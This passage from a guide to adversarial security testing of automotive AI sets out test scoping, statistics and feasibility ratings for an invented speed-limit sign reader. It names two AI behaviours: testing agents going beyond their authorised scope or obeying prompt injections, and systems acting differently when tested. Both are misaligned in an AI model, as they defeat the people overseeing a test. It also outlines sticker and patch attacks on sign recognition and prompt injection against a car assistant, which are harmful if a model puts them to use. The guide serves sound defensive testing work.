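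When defining the attacker's access, it helps to list the people who already have access to the system. Cassou-Mounat, Deniau and colleagues did something similar in *Repport on Cyber-Threat Analysis in Autonomous Vehicular Ecosystems*, written for PRISSMA, a French project on validating the security of AI-based transport. They listed the components, users and assets of a complete automated transport system before deciding which threats the project would keep. The users include passengers, workshop staff who connect directly to the vehicle, remote administrators, and the AI developers who gather training data. They also listed functions that don't use AI, because an attack on one of those can affect the AI.

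A workshop employee could change the sign reader's calibration but probably not its training data, while a developer could change the training data without seeing the car. A stranger at the roadside could do neither but could reach the sign. Gupta and Passerone divide the points where a vision system can be attacked into data, model and input, and the scope can specify which of these the imagined attacker reaches. It should also separate the ability to place objects on or near the road from the ability to send data to the car, since an attacker may have only one of them.

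The attacker's budget covers time, money and equipment, and testers later use it to score the attacker's effort. The scope should keep it separate from the testers' own budget, because a team with three weeks on a track can imitate an attacker who has three weeks, but not one who works on the same camera for two years.

The attacker's knowledge of the model usually falls into one of three levels. With white-box access, the attacker knows the model's structure and parameters, and perhaps its training data. With black-box access, the attacker can only supply inputs and observe outputs. Grey-box access is anything in between, such as knowing the type of model but not its parameters.

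Even black-box access varies in how much of the model's output an attacker can see. A driver sees only the final answer, the speed limit on the dashboard, while someone with the camera unit on a workbench may also be able to read how confident the model was. The final answer alone can be enough for an attack. Gupta and Passerone cite work in which Liu and Hu used only final answers to mislead seven models that interpret three-dimensional scenes.

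An attacker who starts at one of these levels can move to another by buying a unit. Somebody who buys a camera unit can test it for as long as they like without the manufacturer noticing. If they use it to extract a substitute model, they have white-box access to the model they built. An attack developed on the substitute won't always work on the real unit, but Gupta and Passerone describe several attacks that work on more than one model, including printed road posters that make cameras detect objects that aren't there.

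A scope with black-box access should therefore also specify whether the testers may buy a unit, open it and build a substitute. If they may not, the test leaves out something a real attacker could do with commercially available parts.

The carmaker can also give the testers the real model. This often makes sense because the testers can then attack the model during the weeks they would otherwise spend reconstructing it. But the result then shows what an insider could do. Before claiming that an outsider could carry out the same attack, the testers should at least check that it can be developed without the inside information.

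### The conditions

A driving function's operational design domain is the range of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which it is meant to work. Few test campaigns can cover all of it, so the scope has to specify which part the campaign covers.

The choice of test conditions matters more in adversarial testing than in ordinary testing because an attacker can build an attack around a single condition. Gupta and Passerone describe reflective patches, designed by Tsuruoka and colleagues, that cause signs to be misread at night when a car's headlights reach the patches but have no effect by day. Daytime testing would miss them. They also cite an experiment in which Hsiao and colleagues used reflected sunlight to make a model read a 30 km/h sign as 80, which presumably needs a clear day.

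"Daylight" is too vague as a condition. The testers should give the range of brightness at the sign and the direction of the sun, and say what they will do if a cloud covers the sun. They should also say whether dry weather is enough or the road and the sign must be dry too.

Speed affects how long the camera has to read the sign. At 30 km/h, a car takes six seconds to cover the last 50 metres before a sign, but at 80 km/h it takes just over two. A brief misreading caused by an alteration may last long enough to matter at only one of these speeds, and it isn't obvious in advance which. The road type matters too, because a bend or a parked lorry can hide the sign until the car is close.

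The scope must also specify whether a driver is present, since a driver can notice the wrong speed limit and brake. But a test driver's reaction is poor evidence that customers would do the same, because the test driver knows something is about to go wrong and is ready to brake.

Testers can run some tests off the track by showing images to the camera unit on a bench, simulating the whole drive, or using scale models. According to Gupta and Passerone, Oh and Yang tried camouflage patterns on a scale model of a vehicle and in a simulator. These methods are cheaper than track tests, but each leaves out something, such as real glare or the real car's brakes. The scope should state which setting each planned test will use, so that nobody later mistakes a simulated result for one from the road.

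### Choosing tests from the threat analysis

Even a narrow scope allows more tests than anyone has time to run, so testers can use the TARA to choose among them. Yang and colleagues built DefenseWeaver, a tool that uses language models to draft attack trees and rate their risk. They send threats with a risk value of about 3 or more to penetration testing. The threshold is approximate because their text first gives it as greater than 3, then lists combinations of feasibility and impact that score exactly 3. The attacks they later confirmed had values of 3 or more.

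This ambiguity nearly doubles the workload. Yang and colleagues publish a risk table for one vehicle network, with the number of threat scenarios in each cell. Adding up the cells gives 101 scenarios and these totals:

| Selection rule | Scenarios selected |
|---|---|
| Risk value above 3 | 20 |
| Risk value of 3 or above | 37 |
| Attack feasibility of medium or high | 45 |

They describe using the last rule, feasibility of "medium or high", to pick candidates for testing in four real vehicle projects. It selects more scenarios than the risk rule of "3 or above", and only 28 scenarios pass both. The feasibility rule drops nine scenarios with the most serious impact because their feasibility is low, and it adds 17 of moderate impact. For a function that can hurt people, the risk rule seems better because it keeps attacks that are difficult but could kill someone.

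Both rules depend on a feasibility rating that analysts (or a tool) estimate at a desk, and testing is the main way to find out that the estimate was wrong. In the table that Yang and colleagues use, a threat with the most serious impact has a risk value of 3 if its feasibility is low and 2 if it is very low. An analyst who wrongly believes that altering signs takes rare expertise could choose "very low", and then nobody would run the test that would correct the mistake. Such mistakes are particularly likely with attacks on AI because many analysts have little experience of them. Testers should therefore try a few threats below the threshold, starting with those that have a severe impact and the least evidence for their feasibility rating.

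They should also leave time for attacks that aren't in the TARA. Yang and colleagues found that human experts often failed to consider unconventional attacks outside their own experience. Reviewers gave attack trees from the researchers' own tool about twice the experts' average score for novelty. Because the researchers were evaluating their own tool and the reviewers judged ideas on paper, this is better evidence that experts miss attacks than that the tool finds them all.

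A vehicle-level TARA, as Yang and colleagues define it, assumes that attackers can't directly reach the parts inside the car. That assumption fails when an attacker buys the camera unit separately, so the sign reader needs a function-level TARA, which examines individual components, including their hardware, software versions and interfaces.

### Scope for a language-based assistant

Light and weather hardly matter to a voice assistant that summarises messages. Its scope has to describe the following instead:

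- Conversations: which languages, how many turns, whether the assistant remembers earlier conversations, and whether passengers can give it commands as well as the driver.
- Outside text: which messages, web pages and calendar entries the assistant reads, and which of these a stranger could write.
- Connected tools: which services it can use, such as email, payment or navigation, and with whose account.
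- Vehicle functions: which ones it can call, which of them need the driver's confirmation, and whether the answer changes when the car is moving.

The testers should take the last two items from the software's actual permissions, not its marketing description. If the assistant can open the windows, that function is in scope even if the handbook doesn't mention it.

A language model that runs in a data centre is harder to identify than the sign reader, because its operator may change it overnight without any update to the car. The testers should record the operator's version name, if there is one, the date and time of every session, and the carmaker's standing instructions to the model. They should also ask the operator to keep the version fixed during the campaign.

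The attacker may never enter the car or speak to the assistant. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker might only be able to send the driver a message, and the scope should then limit the testers to the same access. The testers should use test accounts and invented contacts, because a successful attack on a real account could send somebody's private messages to a stranger.

### Permission, stop rules and public roads

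The carmaker can't authorise everything on its own. The supplier may own the camera's software and forbid reverse engineering, a cloud company may operate the servers, and the test track may belong to someone else. Yang and colleagues ran their penetration tests jointly with the vehicle manufacturers and reported each of the 11 confirmed attack paths to the manufacturer or supplier responsible. One of their projects covered the route updates take from the manufacturer's cloud to the car, so permission to attack only the car would not have been enough. The written permission should name the people, systems and dates it covers, and a contact who can be reached by phone while tests are running.

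Stop rules set out when the testers should break off, so that nobody has to debate it during a test. Anyone on the site should be able to call a stop. On a track, the obvious reasons to stop are a person or another vehicle in the test area, a speed above the agreed maximum, and a fault in the equipment that the driver uses to take over. The testers should also stop if they access a system or a customer's data that the permission doesn't cover. If they find something that seems to endanger cars already on the road, they should tell the carmaker straight away, without waiting for the report.

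An altered sign on a public road affects everyone who drives past it, including people in cars that nobody is monitoring. Putting one up is also likely to be illegal, whatever the purpose. Attacks on signs therefore belong on a closed track, where the testers should count the altered signs at the end of each day and cover any that drivers can see from a nearby road. Testers can still record unaltered signs on public roads, add the alteration to the recording afterwards, and play it to the camera unit on a bench.

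### Automated testing agents

An automated testing agent is a program, usually built on a language model, that chooses its own next step. It can try far more attacks than a person, but it can also go outside the scope of the test before anyone notices.

DefenseWeaver places mild limits on the attacks it plans. One of its language-model agents drafts attack steps, and another removes those that break rules set by the user, such as a ban on destroying components. These limits are reasonable for a written plan, which an engineer can read before anyone acts on it. An agent that carries out attacks needs stricter limits, because an engineer reads its log only after the attack has happened.

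The testers should enforce the scope with technical controls, because written instructions aren't enough to constrain the agent. It may misread them, or go through a system outside the scope to reach its target. It may also read text during the test that acts as a prompt injection. The agent's network should reach only the listed systems, its passwords should work only there, and it should have no connection to a moving car unless a person approves each run. The switch that stops the agent must work without its cooperation.

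The scope should also record the agent's version, instructions and tools, as it would record a human tester's qualifications. If the agent's model runs on another company's servers, the carmaker and the supplier must consent, because the agent will send their confidential data there.

### Exclusions

Testers should give a reason for every exclusion, because different reasons have different consequences. If the assumed attacker could not carry out an attack, the rest of the scope already rules it out. If another test covers the attack, the reader needs to know which one. If the testers lacked time or equipment, the risk remains unexamined, and they should state this in the scope. Whatever the reason, every exclusion limits what the report can conclude.

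Standard lists of exclusions deserve suspicion. Yang and colleagues let users exclude social engineering (tricking people into giving access), physical destruction of components, and physical attacks such as analysing a chip's emissions. These exclusions may suit some tests. But copying the last one into a test of the sign reader would stop the testers from examining the hardware of a purchased camera unit, and being able to do that is the attacker's main advantage.

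### The scope statement for the sign reader

The following statement is for the fictional sign reader, and its details are also invented. The testers imitate an outsider who has bought a camera unit.

| Element | Scope |
|---|---|
| Function | Reading speed-limit signs, software 4.2.0, with the model included in that version; checksum in the annex |
| Hardware | Series-production camera and control unit in one test car; part numbers in the annex |
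| Calibration | Factory values, which the testers check each morning |
| Market variant | European Union |
| Boundary | From the sign to the speed that the cruise control sets |
| Fallback functions | The driver can brake or switch off the cruise control; version 4.2.0 has no check against the map |
| Attacker's goal | Make the function output a higher limit than the one on the sign |
| Attacker's knowledge | No inside documents; only public information and what the purchased unit reveals |
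| Attacker's access | One purchased camera unit, which the attacker may open, and the road sign; no access to the victim's car |
| Attacker's means | Changing the appearance of the sign; sending no data to the car |
| Attacker's budget | The price of the unit, plus tools and materials on general sale |
| Light and weather | Dry daylight; dry road and sign; brightness limits in the annex |
| Speed | 30 to 80 km/h |
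| Place | Closed track; preparation on a bench with the purchased unit |
| Driver | Present, with a foot ready to brake |
| Source of the tests | The TARA entry for a false speed limit caused by an altered sign, plus time for unplanned attacks within the same limits |
| Permission | Written consent from the carmaker, the camera supplier and the track operator |
| Stop rules | The driver takes over if the car exceeds 80 km/h; everyone stops if a person or another vehicle enters the track, or if an altered sign goes missing |
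| Automated agents | On the bench only, with no connection to the car or the internet |

The exclusions form part of the same statement.

| Exclusion | Reason |
|---|---|
| Night, rain and fog | No time in this campaign; the testers have no evidence that the function is safer then |
| Speeds above 80 km/h | The track is too short for the driver to stop safely |
| Public roads | Other drivers could meet an altered sign |
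| Poisoned training data | The imagined attacker cannot reach the training data |
| False messages on the car's internal network | The conventional penetration test covers them |
| Blinding the camera | This hides the sign but does not produce a higher limit |
| Other software versions and market variants | The carmaker supplied only one car; results may not apply to the others |

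## Running the tests and recording the results

Testers usually try attacks in cheap tests first and repeat only the promising ones in expensive tests. They test the model on stored images, then the software in a simulation, then the real control unit on a bench, and finally the vehicle on a track. An attack that works at one stage may fail at the next.

### The four levels of test

At the first level, testers add an alteration to stored images of signs and compare the model's answers with the true limits. They can test thousands of images quickly, so this is a good way to find which alterations deserve a closer look. It can't establish whether an alteration would still work after printing, in glare or at a distance, or whether the rest of the camera function would act on a wrong answer. *Securing Artificial Intelligence; Security Testing of AI* (TR 104 066, 2024), a technical report from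 the European standards body ETSI, covers only tests of single components like this one, though ETSI notes that testers must also test how the components work together.

Stored images also stay the same whatever the model answers. *AD$^2$* (2026), a study of attacks on end-to-end driving models, describes this open-loop evaluation as insufficient. In a closed loop, the car acts on each answer, and its movement changes what the camera records next.

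A simulation can show whether an attack on a car's detector also changes how the car drives. *Dynamic Deception* (2026) put adversarial patches on the T-shirts of virtual pedestrians, then checked the detector's output and whether the car stopped. It used a simulator because a physical attack would have been costly and possibly dangerous for pedestrians. In a simulator, testers can repeat a run exactly, change one thing at a time, and let the car crash. Whether the result holds on a road depends on how faithful the simulation is, and the report has to state this as a limitation.

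On a bench, the testers run the production software on the real control unit, so the results reflect the unit's image processing and timing. They can send images to the unit electronically, which bypasses the lens and sensor, or show them to the camera on a screen, which includes the lens but adds the screen's flicker and limited brightness. The report should state which method they used.

Testers may also have to change a test so that it can run in real time. Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026), in *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, found that detailed physical models of how weather affects lidar were too slow to run live, so they used simpler approximations. A "fog" test on the bench may therefore differ from the "fog" test on stored data, and the log should record which version was used.

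Only a test on a vehicle includes the real brakes, the vibration and the complete chain from camera to wheels. Vehicle tests differ in how the attack reaches the car. Lambertenghi and colleagues drove a full-size Volkswagen and added disturbances electronically to its live sensor data, so the attack bypassed the lens and the sensor. A printed sticker on a real sign tests those parts as well. In both kinds of test, testers can cover only a few conditions because each run takes minutes and the light changes during the day. If they can't see inside the vehicle's software, they may never learn why an attack failed.

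| Level | What the testers must log |
|---|---|
| Model on stored images | Model checksum; the image set and how they chose it; the alteration software and its settings; the model's answer and confidence for every image |
| Software in simulation | All of the above, plus simulator version, scenario files and random seeds; the simulated camera and car; path, speed and collisions |
| Control unit on a bench | Hardware and software versions; how the images reached the unit; delays and dropped frames; every message the unit sent |
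| Vehicle on a track | Hardware and software versions; calibration; synchronised video, network messages, speed and position; light at the sign; weather; everything the driver did |

*Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a paper on AI systems that predict how their surroundings will change, recommends treating simulation, bench tests and physical trials as separate kinds of evidence. If their results are combined, the method with the most runs dominates the total. For example, if an attack worked in 900 of 1,000 simulated runs and 3 of 10 track runs, the combined success rate would be 89%, which would hide the 30% rate on the track.

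### Why a misread image is not yet a vehicle failure

Other software processes the model's answer before the car acts on it, and can discard a wrong answer. *SoK* (Shen et al., 2022), a survey of attacks on the AI in self-driving cars and defences against them, cites an estimate that an attack could fool a camera's object detector up to 98% of the time and still not affect the software that tracks objects from frame to frame. An error can also come too early to matter, for example when the detector misses an object that is still far away. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites similar work, in which attacks that made the detector fail more than 70% of the time had no effect on the car once the researchers included tracking, planning and control.

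A model's misreading rate alone does not establish whether the car is safe. Lambertenghi and colleagues applied 72 disturbances, such as rain, blur and missing lidar points, to recorded data, to the car's computers on replayed data, and to the moving car. None was a deliberate attack. Some camera disturbances that looked mild on recorded data made the real car leave its lane or caused a collision, partly because the steering errors varied widely and a low average could include a few large ones. Other disturbances strongly affected the model but had little visible effect on the car.

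### Attacks on commercial sign readers

The most relevant evidence for the sign reader comes from tests of cars on general sale. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), a paper for the 2025 NDSS security conference, reports tests of four vehicle models from the 2023 and 2024 model years, all from brands among the 15 best-selling in the United States. The researchers agreed with the manufacturers not to reveal which result belonged to which car.

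Wang and colleagues tested three published attacks that use stickers to hide a sign from a car. The original researchers had not released their code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt the attacks and checked that the rebuilt versions worked about as well as the originals or better. They developed each attack on two publicly available models, as an outsider would have to. They then drove the cars past the altered signs at 5 mph on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons, using a light meter to keep brightness between 25,000 and 30,000 lux.

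The signs were a stop sign and a 25 mph limit. Only one of the four cars could read both, which left five pairs of car and sign. The researchers tested six versions of the attack on each pair, making 30 combinations, and ran each combination three times. The attack worked every time in two combinations, both against the same car's stop sign detection, and never worked in the other 28. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers, where the targets were mostly academic models.

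Wang and colleagues suspected that the cars were remembering signs, so they showed a stationary car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still reacted as if the sign were there. Because such a car needs to recognise a sign only once on the way, an attacker hiding a sign must succeed at every moment when the car could recognise it, while an attacker faking one needs to succeed only once.

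The difference can be enormous. Suppose a car has *m* separate chances to memorise a sign and the attack succeeds at each with probability *x*. If the chances are independent, the success rates for the whole approach are

$$\text{hiding a sign: } x^m \qquad \text{inventing a sign: } 1-(1-x)^m$$

With *x* at 50% and five chances, a hiding attack succeeds in 3% of approaches and an inventing attack in 97%, although a test on single images would give both the same score. The researchers used a more detailed version of this formula to re-examine one of the hiding attacks, with full knowledge of the model. The attack fooled the model in 57% of frames on average, but in only 10% of those taken between 5 and 10 metres from the sign. Its estimated success rate against a car with memory was 6.6%.

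Memory probably doesn't explain the whole result, however, because the one car without it resisted all six versions of the attack, and the car fooled by two versions had it. The low speed also helped the cars, since a car at 5 mph has about six times as long to recognise a sign as it does at 30 mph. By the researchers' formula, the same stickers should work better at normal speed. The formula may also underestimate the attack's success, because neighbouring moments share the same light and the same sticker, so an attack that works at one moment is more likely to work at the next.

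Our sign reader faces a third kind of attack, in which the car detects the sign but misreads the number. Wang and colleagues did not test this, but they point out that the attack has to work close to the sign if a later reading replaces an earlier one, and far away if the car keeps the first reading. The testers should find out which applies before they choose which distances to concentrate on.

### Vehicle-level testing since 2022

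Of the 63 works that Shen and colleagues surveyed in 2022, 16 (25.4%) included some test of the whole driving system, and the rest tested only components. Among attacks on camera object detection, the most studied subject, 7.4% included a system test. By contrast, all the attack studies in an earlier survey of drone security had tested the whole drone. Shen and colleagues thought cost was a major reason for the difference, as a self-driving test vehicle cost about $250,000, and they recommended simulation as the affordable alternative.

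Testing the whole system has become easier since then. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) reports attacks on three complete driving agents in CARLA, a widely used simulator, and judges success by measures such as how much of the route the car completed and how often it left its lane. *MetAdv* (2025) describes a platform that runs attacks on software, hardware and a real vehicle through one interface. Wang and colleagues tested commercial cars, and Lambertenghi and colleagues compared three levels with the same disturbances.

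These are examples, and none of them repeated the 2022 count. In 2026, Lambertenghi and colleagues still described most studies of disturbances as limited to stored data or simulation. A carmaker that receives a test report or research paper should therefore check the level of the test before reading the success rate.

### Fixing the success criterion

If the testers choose the success criterion after the first measured run, what they saw in that run will almost inevitably influence their choice. In another invented example, a suitable criterion for the sign reader is that the cruise control adopts a limit higher than the one on the sign before the car is 50 metres past the sign.

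This criterion describes what the vehicle does, matches the attacker's goal and has a definite end. The end matters because the commercial cars that Wang and colleagues tested displayed a new speed limit only when they were about halfway past the sign, so testers who stopped watching at the sign could have missed the result. If the testers don't want to count a wrong limit that lasts a fraction of a second, the criterion also needs a minimum duration. A wrong limit below the true one would not count here, but the testers should log it because it may help a different attacker.

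The right answer for the sign reader is printed on the sign, but an end-to-end driving model has no single correct steering angle, so it is harder to decide whether it has passed a test. ETSI uses the term "test oracle" for the means of deciding, and describes substitutes for a known right answer. One is to compare the system with another that does the same job, though ETSI acknowledges that the other system may also be wrong. Another is to specify how a change in the input should affect the output. For example, turning a sign by two degrees should not change the speed limit the system reads.

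The criterion for a successful attack on a voice assistant needs to be based on actions, such as sending a message the driver did not request, because a strange reply alone may be harmless. A language model can respond differently to the same text, so testers also have to repeat each attack and count the successes.

The testers should set the rules for discarding a run at the same time. If a cloud takes the brightness outside the agreed range, the run is invalid whether or not the attack worked. The report should list every discarded run with its reason, so that readers can check that the testers didn't discard runs because of their results.

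### Choosing control runs

The simplest control run uses an unaltered sign. Wang and colleagues drove each car past unaltered signs three times, and every car read them correctly every time. Without this baseline, a car that can't read stop signs at all would look like one the attack had fooled.

Besides the unaltered sign, the testers need to try a harmless substitute for the attacker's sticker, such as a plain one of the same size and colour in the same place. Comparing the two stickers helps show whether the attacker's design matters or any sticker would do, which testing the unaltered sign can't show. If the plain sticker also makes the car misread the sign, the attack needs no skill, and ordinary dirt or vandalism could cause the same failure.

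*Towards Safe World Models* recommends using matched natural faults as controls, but warns against concluding too much from the results, because a system that copes well with random disturbances may still fail against someone who searches for its weak points.

Testers should do the control runs under the same conditions as the attack runs. If they did all the attack runs in the morning and all the controls in the afternoon, the change in sunlight could explain the difference in results. Mixing the two in random order within each session is better. The person who decides whether a run met the criterion should preferably work from the logs, without knowing which sticker was on the sign.

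### Recording the attack effort

If a report records no successful attack, the system may be strong or the attacks may have been weak. Talluri (2026), an independent researcher, reports in the preprint *AUTO-ART* that Croce and Hein re-tested more than 50 image models that had defences against attack, using a stronger standard set of attacks. All but one proved less robust than the original evaluations had suggested, often by more than 10 percentage points. These were not vehicle systems, but weak attacks caused the overestimates and could do the same in any adversarial test.

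The record of effort should contain:

- Attempts: how many different designs the testers tried, and how many runs they gave each.
- Queries: how many inputs they showed to the model or the unit while developing the attack.
- Computing time, with the type of hardware.
- Working time, separately for each tester.
- The stopping rule: what would make them give up on an attack, or stop improving it.
- Failed attempts: what they tried that didn't work, and at which level it failed.

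Queries and computing time need separate entries because an attack can use little computing time but many queries, or the reverse. In a table of attack techniques, ETSI rates one technique high for computing efficiency and low for query efficiency. The number of queries matters less for a purchased camera unit than for a model on a company's server, where the company may notice the queries.

Leaving out failures can greatly inflate the apparent success rate. If Wang and colleagues had reported only the two combinations that worked, readers would have seen a success rate of 100%.

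Testers who try many designs and report the best one can overstate its success rate. Suppose they try 40 stickers ten times each, and every sticker has a true success rate of 20%. There is about a 74% chance that at least one sticker works in five or more of its ten runs, so the testers would probably report a sticker that works at least half the time. They can avoid this by choosing the design first, then calculating its success rate only from new runs.

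Testers also have to fix the number of measured runs in advance, because stopping when they like the results so far will bias the rate, even if they mean well.

### When testing is adequate

Engineers often judge the progress of ordinary software testing by coverage, the share of the program's code that the tests have run. Researchers have proposed similar measures for neural networks, such as the share of artificial neurons that the test inputs activate. ETSI considers these measures insufficient for making networks more robust and advises against relying on them alone. A set of images could activate every neuron in the sign reader without including any sticker that fools it.

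ETSI prefers that testers decide when to stop by using a direct measure of robustness and a goal they set beforehand. One such measure is how much an attacker can change a single image before the model's answer changes. If the goal is that no change below a certain size should alter the answer, the testers know when the model has met it. ETSI warns that calculating a guarantee that covers all inputs may not be feasible for a large network.

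This approach suits the first level of testing better than the track because it measures the size of a change by the differences between pixels, and a sticker makes a large difference to a small area. On the track, testers can apply the same principle by agreeing in advance on the number of runs and the success rate they will tolerate, though ETSI doesn't specify either number.

ETSI counts a test as passed if it detects no vulnerability. That result depends on how hard the testers looked, so the report should record the testing effort alongside each pass. A system may also recognise test inputs and behave differently during a test. Testers can reduce this risk by using road signs the supplier has never seen and a car with ordinary production software.

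### The success rate and its uncertainty

In the invented track test of the sign reader, the testers made 60 runs with the adversarial sticker and 60 with a plain one. They divided each set evenly among six sessions.

| Measure | Adversarial sticker | Plain sticker |
|---|---|---|
| Single frames that the model misread | 78% | Not part of the comparison |
| Runs in which the car accepted a higher limit | 21 of 60 (35%) | 1 of 60 (1.7%) |

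The attack caused the software to misread 78% of frames but succeeded only 35% of the time, because some misread frames gave a lower limit and in others the reading changed too quickly for the software to accept it. Readers given only the 78% figure would think the attack works more than twice as often as it does.

Another 60 runs would probably not give exactly 21 successes again, so the rate needs an interval. The Wilson interval is a good choice for small numbers of runs:

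$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\;\pm\; z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

Here $\hat p$ is the observed success rate, *n* is the number of runs, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. If the test were repeated many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate. With $\hat p = 0.35$ and $n = 60$, the centre is 0.359 and the half-width is 0.117, so the interval runs from about 24% to 48%.

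For the control runs, the interval is about 0.3% to 9%, well below that of the attack. The simpler textbook formula, the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, would put the lower end for the controls at −1.6%, which is impossible. It also fails when every run has the same result. For an attack that works in three runs out of three, it gives an interval from 100% to 100%, while Wilson's formula gives 44% to 100%. (The opposite case, an attack that never works, comes up in retesting.)

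Wang and colleagues faced this problem because every combination in their study gave three identical results. They argued that a few more runs would probably not have changed the results, since each approach gave the car several chances to read the sign. That is reasonable, but it is a judgment about the cars that three runs can't confirm. They also estimated that 30 runs for each sign would take at least ten hours per vehicle, by which time the light would be completely different.

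### Runs in the same session

Spreading the runs over several sessions keeps the light similar within each one, but the Wilson formula treats all 60 runs as independent. Runs in the same session share the weather, the calibration and the way the sticker was applied, so they tend to succeed or fail together.

Suppose the six sessions had 7, 1, 6, 2, 4 and 1 successes in ten runs each. Independent runs would produce a standard deviation of about 1.5 successes between sessions, but here it is 2.6. A standard calculation that compares the variation between sessions with the variation within them gives a correlation of about 0.2. (A correlation of 0 would mean that the sessions made no difference, and 1 that all runs in a session had the same result.)

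The design effect shows how much information the clustering costs:

$$\text{design effect}=1+(m-1)\rho=1+(10-1)\times 0.2=2.8$$

In this formula, *m* is the number of runs per session and $\rho$ is the correlation. Dividing 60 by 2.8 gives about 21 effective runs. Using that number in the Wilson formula widens the interval from 24%–48% to about 19%–56%. If the control runs were equally clustered, their interval would extend up to about 18%, just below the attack interval.

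Six sessions are too few to estimate the correlation well, and this interval is probably still a little too narrow. A correlation of 0.5 would leave only 11 effective runs. The report should therefore give each session's result so that readers can repeat the calculation with a different correlation.

It also follows that more sessions help more than longer ones:

| Plan, at a correlation of 0.2 | Total runs | Effective runs |
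|---|---|---|
| 6 sessions of 10 runs | 60 | 21 |
| 6 sessions of 20 runs | 120 | 25 |
| 12 sessions of 5 runs | 60 | 33 |

With only six sessions, even an unlimited number of runs would give no more information than 30 independent ones. If the track is available for a fixed number of hours, spreading them over more days is better, even though the testers then spend more of their time setting up.

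The commercial study is an extreme case because all three runs of each combination gave the same result. Its 90 runs therefore provide about as much information about the overall success rate as 30 would.

### The minimum evidence record

The table lists the minimum the testers should record for one finding, using the invented sign reader as the example. Where an entry names a kind of information, the testers would fill in the actual value instead.

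| Item | Entry for the sign reader |
|---|---|
| Identification | Number of the finding, dates of the runs, names of the testers, class of attack (evasion) |
| System under test | Software 4.2.0, model checksum, part numbers, calibration at the start of each session |
| Level of test | Vehicle on a track; attack developed on a bench with a purchased camera unit |
| Conditions | Dry daylight; brightness, sun direction and speed for every run |
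| Success criterion | Cruise control adopts a higher limit than the sign's before the car is 50 metres past it; date on which the testers fixed this |
| Attack runs | 21 successes in 60 runs; by session 7, 1, 6, 2, 4 and 1 out of 10 |
| Control runs | 1 success in 60 runs with a plain sticker, mixed with the attack runs; results by session |
| Uncertainty | 24% to 48% if the runs were independent; 19% to 56% with a correlation of 0.2 within sessions |
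| Component result | 78% of single frames misread, recorded separately from the vehicle result |
| Attack effort | Designs tried, queries, computing and working time, stopping rule, failed attempts |
| Discarded runs | Every one, with its reason and its result |
| Raw evidence | Video, network messages and light readings for every run, with checksums; the stickers themselves, in secure storage |

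## Judging how exploitable a finding is

The success rate measures how reliably an attack works. Exploitability also depends on how easy the attack is to carry out, which analysts have to judge and express as an attack feasibility rating. For the altered speed-limit sign, they could defend a rating of either high or very low, depending on the method they use and the attacker they assume.

### The three methods in Annex G

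The standard doesn't prescribe a rating method, but its Annex G gives three examples. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (Breier and Hou, 2026) describes all three and compares how each treats attacks on a car's hardware.

The simplest method is based only on the attack vector, or route to the target. Feasibility is high for an attack over a network, medium for one from an adjacent position (such as Bluetooth range), low for a local attack (such as through software already on the device), and very low for one that needs physical access.

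Another method borrows from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to score flaws in software. The analyst chooses a level for each of four metrics, looks up its weight and multiplies:

$$E = 8.22 \times V \times C \times P \times U$$

Here *V* is the attack vector, *C* is the attack's complexity, *P* is the privileges the attacker needs beforehand, and *U* is whether the attack requires a user to do something. A higher exploitability score *E* means an easier attack, and a score of 1.05 or less means very low feasibility.

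The most detailed method is attack potential, which adds up points for the effort an attack takes.

| Factor | Levels and points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to 1 day: 0; up to 1 week: 1; up to 1 month: 4; up to 6 months: 17; more than 6 months: 19 |
| Specialist expertise | Layman: 0; proficient: 3; expert: 6; multiple experts: 8 |
| Knowledge of the item or component | Public: 0; restricted: 3; confidential: 7; strictly confidential: 11 |
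| Window of opportunity | Unlimited: 0; easy: 1; moderate: 4; difficult: 10 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0; specialised: 4; bespoke: 7; multiple bespoke: 9 |

A higher total means more effort and therefore lower feasibility:

| Total | Attack feasibility |
|---|---|
| 0 to 13 | High |
| 14 to 19 | Medium |
| 20 to 24 | Low |
| 25 and above | Very low |

Elapsed time covers finding the weakness, developing the attack and carrying it out. Knowledge means information about the product, such as design documents, and expertise means general skill. The window of opportunity is how much access the attacker has to the target and for how long.

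A carmaker can't switch between these three methods and expect the same answers. *In-depth exploration on ISO/SAE 21434 and its correlations with existing standards* (Costantino, De Vincenzi and Matteucci) cites work by Powley and colleagues that found them neither equivalent nor interchangeable.

### Why two of the methods rate physical attacks very low

Under the attack-vector method, physical attacks rate very low by definition. The CVSS method leads to the same result, though less obviously. Breier and Hou point out that the weight for a physical vector is 0.20, and that the other three weights can't exceed 0.77, 0.85 and 0.85. The highest possible score for a physical attack is therefore

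$$8.22 \times 0.20 \times 0.77 \times 0.85 \times 0.85 = 0.91$$

This is below the limit of 1.05, so even the easiest physical attack rates very low. The maximum is 2.52 for a local attack, 2.84 for an adjacent one and 3.89 for one over a network.

As a result, these methods can't distinguish a well-protected component from an unprotected one. Suppose all the cars of one type share a secret key. An attack to extract the key rates very low whether the key can be read through a debug port that engineers forgot to lock or sits in a chip that an independent laboratory has tested against attack.

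Breier and Hou examined ten published attacks on automotive components or protocols, including attacks on remote keys, immobilisers and gateway computers. All ten needed physical access for the hardware step, so both methods would rate them very low, even though researchers had carried out every one. Breier and Hou chose the attacks deliberately and included only successes, so the ten are not a representative sample. They still show that a "very low" rating under these methods is a poor guide to whether an attack is practical.

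*PSP Framework* (Oberti, Sanchez and colleagues, 2023) makes a similar criticism for engine control units, where the likely attacker is the car's owner, who wants more power or lower running costs and has unlimited time with the car. The framework adjusts the attack-vector table according to how much people discuss a modification on Twitter. This may work for engine tuning, which owners talk about openly. It wouldn't help with an adversarial sticker placed by a stranger, because the framework leaves the table unchanged for attacks that happen without the owner's knowledge.

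### Whether a roadside object counts as physical access

An attacker who alters a speed-limit sign needs physical access to the sign but not to the car. Whether this counts as a physical attack depends on whether the term is defined as requiring access to the car.

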